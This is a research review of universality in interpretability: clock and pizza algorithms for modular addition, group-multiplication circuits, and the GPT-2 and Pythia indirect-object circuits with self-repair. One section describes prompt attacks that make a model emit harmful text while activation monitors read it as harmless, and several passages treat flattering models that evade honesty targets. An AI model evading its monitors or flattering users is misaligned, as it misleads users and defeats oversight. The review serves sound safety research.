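"Zoom In" (Olah et al., 2020) claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called the claim speculative and its evidence anecdotal. Units that detect curves and units that detect a boundary between a finely patterned area and a smooth one appeared repeatedly in image classifiers with several architectures, and also in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. But the paper acknowledged that two units can respond to much the same images while detecting different things, such as fur and a dog's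 body. It said that if the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

Image classifiers are poorly suited to studying whole algorithms because nobody has a list of the algorithms they might use. Researchers therefore turned to small arithmetic tasks, where the mathematics is well understood.

### Adding on a clock face

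Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Most of the networks below add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs addition modulo p. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm in three steps. First, the network places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock.

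1. The network looks up the points for the two inputs, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It adds the angles with two identities from trigonometry:
 cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
 sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the candidate with the highest score.

For 10 + 3, the number 10 is at 300 degrees, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, the point (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which stands for 1.

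The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87. On a circle of 59 numbers, the neighbours would score 0.994. The network widens this gap by adding up scores from several frequencies. At frequency 5, each hour covers 150 degrees, so neighbouring numbers are far apart.

| Candidate for 10 + 3 | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
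| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both frequencies, the correct answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. Its second step multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, because attention weights depend on the content of the text. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with fixed attention weights, so it could only add the two inputs at that stage. It still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

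They named its algorithm the pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of on the rim. The network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees but further out, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, which again stands for 1. The network can approximately double an angle t by computing |cos t| − |sin t|, which stays close to cos 2t. Units that use ReLU can easily compute absolute values, as in the hand-built network for comparing pairs.

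The two algorithms give the candidates different scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock always gives the correct answer a score of 1, while the pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle. The pizza fails when two numbers are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Adding more circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

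Zhong and colleagues compared the network with fixed attention to one with ordinary attention, using four tests:

- They measured how the score responds to a small change in each input's activations. Averaging treats the inputs alike, while multiplication in general does not. The two responses had an average similarity of 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.
- They measured how far the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale where 1 means no dependence. The results were 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
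- They removed all but one circle from each network. The accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to 33% and reached zero at certain distances. The accuracy of the other network did not depend on distance.
- They fitted both formulas to the fixed-attention network's scores after isolating a circle. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%.

If the pizza algorithm were unknown, the last result would look like decent support for the clock algorithm. The two formulas share a factor, so the wrong one fits fairly well. Similarly, a wrong hypothesis about a network's variables can have a high interchange-intervention accuracy.

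Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, probably because attention benefits less from extra width than the layers that add do. Some networks may be hybrids that run the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

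These two algorithms do not cover everything the networks learned. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. Both can be true if circles are typical of the architectures people usually train, since many of the transformers in Zhong and colleagues' sample had partly disabled attention.

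### One template for both algorithms

Zhong and colleagues treated their result as evidence that even a simple task has diverse solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

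By the Chinese remainder theorem, the sums modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine the sum modulo 12. For 10 + 3, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 0, so the answer has remainder 1 modulo 3 and must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. The remainders modulo 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so the answer has remainder 1 modulo 4 and must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so the answer is 1. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers with the same remainder.

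A wave can pick out a coset. On 12 numbers, a wave that completes four cycles repeats every three numbers, so it can peak at exactly 1, 4, 7 and 10. But 59 is prime and has no smaller moduli to work with, and no wave repeats exactly before going through all 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset,

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where d is the step that takes the wave from one value to the nearest one. In the table above, the step at frequency 5 is also 5. The numbers 3, 8, 1, 6 and 11 form an approximate coset around 1, with scores of 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5. At frequency 1, the corresponding set is 11, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two sets share 1, 3 and 11, and adding the scores singles out 1.

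The abstract algorithm is to take a few frequencies at random, build units that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and add up their outputs. McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. With n numbers and m random frequencies, the correct answer beats every other candidate by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

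For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies give a 90% chance of a lead above 0.5. Making the modulus a thousand times larger adds only about six frequencies. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies, which is consistent with this estimate.

McCracken and colleagues tested transformers with fixed attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and networks without attention, each with one to four layers and under many training settings. When they replaced first-layer units with the sum of a simple wave in the input a and a simple wave in the input b, the networks stayed accurate in most settings. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, the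 networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

The template is loose, however. It would fit a network that combines waves in almost any way, though not one that memorised all 3,481 sums. McCracken and colleagues note that any wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the argument depends on the evidence that units compute waves. They place the template at the top of Marr's three levels, though it seems to belong in the middle, since it describes how a network gets the sum and not just which sum it gets. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding is an exception because it uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, and it is not clear why adding a layer reduces this to a handful.

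Later mathematical work suggests that even more of the details can vary. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network can add modulo an odd prime using any non-zero frequencies, if each unit's output wave is shifted by the sum of the shifts of its two input waves. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that idealised networks built partly or wholly from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as they get wider. An alignment target defined in terms of smooth waves could therefore exclude a network that adds correctly by much the same method.

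### A second look at the clock networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, makes the stronger claim that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention compute the same thing, and that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

They took all the first-layer units with a given frequency and treated those units' values before ReLU on each pair of inputs as one point. If every unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, the 3,481 points form either a disc or a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They form the disc, made up of the pizza's midpoints, if each unit shifts its two waves by the same amount. If the shifts are independent, the points form the torus, which keeps the two circles separate. Flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc.

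Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested networks that Zhong's team had published and found that the clock network formed a disc, as the pizza network did. In both cases, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The torus appeared in a plain network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja's team also trained hundreds of networks and compared which input pair each unit responded to most. By their measure, networks with fixed attention differed from those with ordinary attention by about 0.02, and both sets differed by about 0.1 from plain networks that add their inputs.

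This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but it doesn't show that the clock never occurs. The proof assumes units that add waves, which rules out a clock at that stage. That assumption fits the first layer well, but Zhong's tests concern the whole network, and they gave clearly different results for the two networks. The two networks could have the same geometry in one layer and still differ in how much the final score depends on the distance between the inputs. Independently comparing both kinds of measurement on the same networks would help settle this.

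### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is a special case of group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a cyclic group, in which repeating one step reaches every member. The shuffles of n cards form a group called Sₙ. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters. S₅ has 120 members and S₆ has 720.

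Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks handle all such groups in one way, with the clock as a special case. Their account relies on representations, which assign a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation cannot be split into smaller ones. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that the cyclic group's irreducible representations correspond to rotations at different frequencies. In the account Chughtai and colleagues give, a network multiplies the matrices for a and b and compares the result with each candidate answer. They found one family of algorithms across their networks, but the representations varied from network to network, much as frequencies do in modular addition.

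In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues interpret similar networks differently. They report that a one-layer network trained on S₅ and S₆ solves the task perfectly by using cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and a coset is the set produced by combining one member of the group with every member of the subgroup. For example, the shuffles that leave the first card where it is form a subgroup, and each of its cosets contains all the shuffles that send the first card to a particular place. If one shuffle sends the first card to third place and the next sends the third card to second place, the combined shuffle sends the first card to second place, and enough facts like this determine the whole combined shuffle.

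McCracken and colleagues take Stander's result to refute the idea that networks always use representations in the way Chughtai's team described. But Stander's coset account is mathematically close to Chughtai's. We can write a shuffle as a matrix with a 1 in row k and column i if it moves the card in place i to place k, and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle, so the matrices form a representation. Each entry also records whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset. Activations that encode these matrices therefore fit both accounts, which differ only over whether the network multiplies the matrices or checks which cosets its inputs belong to.

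Researchers can decide between competing explanations only by intervening on the network. Stander and colleagues warn that the evidence for a circuit found by inspection is at first correlational, and that a proposed mechanism should count as a theory until researchers have tested it thoroughly. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross offer a more unified account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They test an explanation by using it to prove bounds on a network's accuracy.

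Recent theory mostly describes these networks in terms of representations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose units square their inputs. Each unit specialises in one irreducible representation, and the network learns the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. If this also holds for more ordinary networks, a developer could use the encoding to predict some of the variation between them. McCracken and colleagues instead conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. Their own experiments cover only cyclic groups, and they rely on Stander's work for shuffles, so many other groups are still untested.

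### What counts as the same mechanism

Much of this disagreement comes from using "universality" for two hypotheses. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations converge too. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) considers it unresolved which hypothesis holds, because researchers have not systematically measured how similar the learned components are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent work in which the apparent convergence of representations depended crucially on how the researchers compared them.

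Even within one small task, two levels are too few. The clock and pizza networks agree under some descriptions and differ under others:

| Description | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Which sum the network computes | Same |
| Whether it adds up waves that peak near the answer | Same |
| Shape formed by first-layer units of one frequency | Nearly the same |
| How the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs | Different |
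| How the score responds to a small change in each input | Different |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Can differ between any two training runs |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* shows the same pattern in an experiment where Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva knew the right answer. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They built 100 networks for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. To compare two networks without naming their algorithms, Sun and Toneva alter parts of each that do not matter for the task, then check whether one network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other network.

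The score was high for networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A strict threshold therefore separates individual procedures, while a looser one mainly separates sorting from counting. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction because definitions without one had absurd consequences.

A portable target is a mechanism-based target that applies to a new model without being redefined. Finding a level of abstraction at which all good models agree is not enough to define one, as modular addition shows. A target that required only the abstract algorithm would accept both the clock and the pizza. This would be fine if the developer cared only about correct sums under normal conditions. If the network had to stay reliable when its activations were noisy, the developer would need a target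 that limits how far the score may fall for nearly opposite numbers. Neither target should mention particular frequencies, since retraining could change them without changing anything the developer cares about.

Similarly, honest and flattering models might both fit the description "add up several signals and give the verdict with the highest total". An honesty target defined at that level would be easy to apply to new models, but flattering models would also meet it. Even if every honest model examined so far shared some more detailed structure, honesty might not depend on it.

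## The indirect object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and nobody has a list of the algorithms it might follow. Several teams have studied the indirect object task in language models of different sizes and from different developers, so it is a good test of whether an account of one model's mechanism also holds for another.

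### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit GPT-2 small uses for the indirect object task. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but most later work on the task starts from their circuit.

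The task gives the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right name is Mary. The model gives each name a logit, a score that it converts into a probability for the next word. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. A simple procedure would also find the right name: list all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

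GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to each position up to that point and copies information from the positions with high weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" those positions.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that write it, then searching for the heads that influence those, and so on back to the input. To test a route, they ran the model on a sentence but replaced the signal that one head sends along that route with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the right name's lead fell sharply, the route mattered. This technique, path patching, is an interchange intervention on a single route through the network.

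The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Six of the groups are active in ordinary use, and on the example sentence they work as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
2. Two more groups get the same information by a longer route. Previous token heads copy "John" onto the next word, "and" or "went" depending on the order of the names. Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to that word, which also reveals where the first "John" was.
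3. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output makes the next group attend less to "John".
4. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.
5. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.

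The S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. So the model mostly excludes a position in the sentence, whereas the simple procedure excludes a name. Sutter and colleagues used a single variable for this task, the order of the names, which fits this mechanism better than a variable for the repeated name would.

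When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the correct name's lead. They also tested whether the circuit and the full model respond alike to losing the same heads. The two responded alike to losing random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst cases found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original lead of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

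The circuit still led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence before the final clause that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues grant that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The prediction also required only the three-step procedure, not the list of 26 heads.

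### The colour of a pencil

The same heads are also used in other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first reproduced the circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and then studied how that model handles a task called Colored Objects. The prompt begins with a worked example to show that the answer should be a colour. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. The correct answer is "blue".

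The two tasks have little in common linguistically, but both require the model to choose one of several words it has already read. Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour. Many of these mover heads also copy names in the indirect object task.

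The circuits differ in how the model directs the mover heads. In the indirect object task, inhibition heads reduce their attention to the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads pick up the word "pencil" from the question and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherer heads' attention from the final position to the words they read, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. When they blocked the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

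That was also roughly the model's normal accuracy, a poor 49.6%. The inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave more like the one for the indirect object task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. More importantly for the claim of reuse, later heads responded as expected from the indirect object circuit, which there would have been no reason to expect if the two tasks just happened to involve the same heads.

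The figure of 78% (25 out of 32) depends on which heads count as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also point out that not all tasks share circuits, since the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17…", has essentially no heads in common with the one for indirect objects.

An alignment target that required or banned mover heads would make little sense, because these heads copy whatever the earlier heads direct them to, whether a name or a colour. In a model that judges business plans, similar heads might copy a verdict based on the evidence or one the user hopes to hear. An honesty requirement therefore has to concern the signal that selects the verdict and what that signal depends on.

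### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the seventh group of heads in GPT-2 small by accident. To check whether they had missed any name mover heads, they removed all the ones they had found. They expected the circuit to fail, but the right name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. Of the eight strongest backups, four closely resembled ordinary name movers. The rest behaved differently before the removal, and one of them seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

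Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backup components. But in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's effect on factual recall in two ways. One measure was the layer's direct contribution to the answer's score. The other was the change in the final score when they removed the layer and let the later layers recompute. Some layers had a large effect by the first measure and a small one by the second, because later layers typically restored about 70% of the lost effect.

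They identified two causes. Sometimes another attention layer contributes more to the answer's score than it normally would. Some late layers also normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when that score has already fallen. For example, suppose a head adds 3 points to Mary's score and a later layer normally subtracts 2. If the later layer subtracts nothing once the head is removed, Mary's score falls by 1 point instead of 3.

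Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that self-repair also occurs outside a few narrow tasks. They removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary training text. Later components compensated, but imperfectly and unevenly, and on some prompts they overcorrected.

Self-repair causes two kinds of error for a target tied to one component. Suppose a developer finds a head that carries information about the user's hopes into the verdict, and the target requires this head to have no influence. Removing the head meets the target, but backup heads may carry the same information and the model may keep flattering people. Now suppose the target requires a particular head to carry what the model computes to be true, and testers check this by removing the head. The verdicts barely change because other heads compensate, so an honest model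 fails the test.

### A case against mechanistic safety work

Some AI safety researchers think self-repair raises a broader problem for interpretability. They describe most interpretability work as causal-mechanistic, meaning it assumes researchers can break a system into causal parts and use them to explain and predict its behaviour. This work uses interventions to infer what each part does. If a network can reroute its computation whenever someone intervenes, they argue, the results are weaker evidence about its normal operation than they seem.

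They combine this with a second finding, about monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for additions to a prompt that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to the monitor. The monitors caught almost nothing, while the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then retrained the monitor on these activations more than 70 times in a row, and each time they found a new attack that evaded it.

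On this view, harmfulness and the recall of a fact are multiply realizable, much as pain is on Putnam's account, so neither is tied to a fixed set of directions or layers. The critics conclude that better monitors will not be enough, that the causal-mechanistic approach has built-in limits for safety work, and that the problem will get worse as models grow.

The argument is convincing against targets that name a component or a fixed pattern of activation, but weaker against targets stated over the variables of a causal model. When the backup heads in GPT-2 small took over, the model still copied the right name, so whatever determined which name to copy had survived the change. In the terms used for the pigeon and cholesterol examples, the identity of the copying heads is almost irrelevant to the answer once the choice of name is fixed. The ordinary and backup heads are then two realizers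 of one step, and a target that mentions only the step can cover both. Putnam likewise took multiple realizability as a reason to describe minds functionally.

This reply does not address the attacks on monitors. A target can include a separate alignment map for each new model, which would help if every model encoded harmfulness in its own way. But in these attacks the encoding changed from one prompt to the next within a single model. A variable for harmfulness may still have been present and controlled the output in a form the monitor did not detect, or the model may have produced the same output through a different mechanism. The attacks don't show which of these happened, because they show only that the monitor's reading was wrong. A developer who relies on an alignment map would need to test it on prompts optimised to break it, as well as on new names and topics.

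### Changing heads in Pythia

The reply assumes that a network keeps its higher-level steps when its parts change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for this on the indirect object task. It uses the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

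Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On a different task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost this function late in training, just as another head acquired it. The model's performance stayed roughly level throughout. Tigges and colleagues think that self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they did not test this.

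To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they identified the circuit at the end of training, then measured how much each of its three steps mattered in earlier checkpoints. For each step, they disrupted the heads expected to perform it and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting every head that could have performed it. A result of 100% would mean that the expected heads performed the whole step.

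The results changed little once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. The heads that directly set the names' scores accounted for more than 70% of the effect at their step, and the heads at the other steps generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at theirs. The results were similar for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although larger models generally used more components.

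If the expected heads account for 60% of a step, other heads account for the remaining 40%, and nobody has shown that those other heads follow the same procedure. The method also starts from a known algorithm and looks for heads that fit it at each stage, so it could overlook a second algorithm running alongside it. Several explanations can fit even one small network, as happened with the exclusive-or networks. Tigges and colleagues stress that all the models come from one family, with a shared architecture and training setup, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

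### How the GPT-2 and Pythia circuits differ

The broad steps are the same in both families. The model detects the repeated name, turns the attention of the name mover heads away from it, and copies the other name. The families differ most clearly in the heads that lower a name's score. In GPT-2 small, these heads, called negative name movers, attend to the correct name and so work against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues call the corresponding heads in Pythia copy suppression heads and found that they help. Both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more frequent name, which is the wrong one.

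This doesn't separate the two families. Merullo and colleagues found a single active negative mover head in GPT-2 medium, and it also helps, because it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's score. It was the most important head for the right name's lead.

| Model | Effect of the heads that lower a name's score | Duplicate token heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Lower the right name | Yes |
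| GPT-2 medium | Lower the wrong name | Yes |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Lower the wrong name | No |
| Larger Pythia models | Lower the wrong name | Yes |

Whether two of these models have the same circuit therefore depends on which differences one counts. They all do if one counts only the three broad steps. GPT-2 medium resembles the Pythia models in the effect of its suppressing heads, and the smallest Pythia model in the table differs from the others in whether it has duplicate token heads. A portable target for this task could safely ignore the duplicate token heads, because induction heads supply the same information. The effect of the suppressing heads might matter for predicting how confident the model will be in its answer.

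### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

All these comparisons needed people to work out each circuit by hand. Sun and Toneva's method in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids having to say what either model's algorithm is. It rests on the principle that two interpretations are the same if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the method takes samples:

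1. Find the parts of each model that do not matter for the task.
2. Alter those parts at random to produce variants of each model. Each variant should still follow the original's algorithm.
3. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and record their hidden states on the same inputs.
4. Check whether the first variant's hidden states are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the other model's variant. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of states into the other.
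5. Repeat with the two models' roles reversed, and do the whole thing n times.

If s is the number of comparisons in which the sibling was closer, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

The n rounds give 2n comparisons. If the two models follow the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer in about half of them, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. With 100 rounds, the score would be 0.9 if the sibling were closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons, and 0.1 if it were closer in 190.

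Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on the 600 networks already described, which sort or count to check a list of the numbers from 1 to 10. One procedure sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which works because sorting puts equal numbers side by side. Another replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats. They varied the architecture from two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer. The score still separated the procedures, so it was not just detecting networks with the same architecture.

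Sun and Toneva then applied it to the indirect object task, with 10 variants of each model and 200 sentences. To make the variants, they replaced the output of attention heads outside the known circuits with what those heads produce when the names are swapped. The average score was only 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. They take this as support for studying a small model in place of a large one from the same family.

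The scores within families do support that, at least for this task. The low score between families is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and architecture as well as circuits, and any of these differences could make their hidden states dissimilar. Sun and Toneva treat the two GPT-2 models as sharing one circuit and the Pythia models as sharing another, which fits some of the differences in the table but not the suppressing heads. Running the same test on a task that both families are known to solve in the same way would help, because a low score would show that the method was detecting differences between families rather than between algorithms.

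Self-repair creates another difficulty. Sun and Toneva suggest that users of the method do not need to find a full circuit, only parts that can be removed individually without changing behaviour. But a part can pass this test because other parts compensate for its loss, so an experimenter who altered several such parts at once might change the algorithm without noticing. The published circuits reduce this risk for the indirect object task, but a new task would not have them.

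### Why the level has to come first

Sun and Toneva prove that whether two models share an algorithm depends on the level at which we describe them. If matching at a single level were enough, any two models that give the same answers would share an algorithm, because we could always choose the level that has only an input and an output. An honest adviser and a flatterer would then share an algorithm on any task where their answers agreed.

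Looking for a common level further down does not help either. We can take any two networks that give the same answers and build a third that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Each original network is then a correct abstraction of the third, however different their procedures are.

We therefore have to fix the variables, and the permitted ways of matching them to a network, before asking whether two models are the same. In Sun and Toneva's method, the experimenter makes this choice implicitly in the second step, when she decides which alterations leave the algorithm intact. If she alters only heads that play no part in the task, the comparison includes fairly fine details of how each model finds the name. If she also allowed backup heads to replace name movers, the variants of each model would differ more from one another, and two models that differed only in which of these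 heads they used could count as the same.

A more abstract description also makes the evidence weaker. Leaving out several error terms, Sun and Toneva prove that

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(R₁, R₂).

Here d(A₁, A₂) is the distance between two interpretations, d(R₁, R₂) is the distance between the two models' hidden states, and each κ measures how much the networks that implement an interpretation can differ from one another. If an interpretation is very detailed, κ is small, and similar hidden states guarantee similar interpretations. If it is so abstract that almost any network implements it, κ is large and the guarantee is weak. So making a target apply to more kinds of network also makes similarity between two models less informative about whether both meet it.

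### Predicting a larger model's circuit

Finding circuits takes a lot of computation, and the methods become less reliable as models grow. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most direct searches are still done on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller model's.

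Their method scores every attention head and every other processing block in the small model by its importance to a task. A table of learned weights converts these scores into predicted scores for the parts of the large model. To train the table, they run the large model on a corrupted input while mixing in activations saved from a run on the normal input. Parts with higher predicted scores get more of their normal activation back. Training adjusts the table to bring the model's output close to normal while restoring as few parts as possible. The training does not require the large model's actual circuit.

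Shao and colleagues tested the predictions on six tasks. They kept only the highest-scoring parts of the large model and measured how much of its behaviour survived, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Untrained tables scored 0.25. For predictions from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one, tables trained on five tasks averaged 0.44 on the task left out. Searching the large model directly averaged 0.38, perhaps because the search works better on small models.

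The gains on the indirect object task were small. A table trained on the other tasks scored 0.31, one trained on the task itself scored 0.35, and the direct search scored 0.28. A control in which the small model's scores were shuffled also scored 0.28. The control's gain over an untrained table was half the first table's gain and about a third of the second's, so part of the improvement did not depend on knowing which parts of the small model mattered.

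Transfer was also much weaker between other pairs of models. On multiple-choice questions, the best prediction for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scored 0.51, against 1.02 for a direct search. From the smallest Qwen-2.5 model to the next size up, the prediction scored 0.30 and the direct search 1.07. Shao and colleagues report this as a recovery of 28%, but an untrained table scores 0.25, so the prediction achieved only about 6% of the direct search's improvement over that baseline. They did not try to transfer circuits between the two families.

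Even an accurate prediction of this kind would give a developer only a list of important parts, without showing which ones detect a repeated name, which ones copy the answer, or what signal connects the two groups. For the honesty requirement, the list could narrow the search for the variables in a new model, but the developer would still have to find them and test them by intervention.

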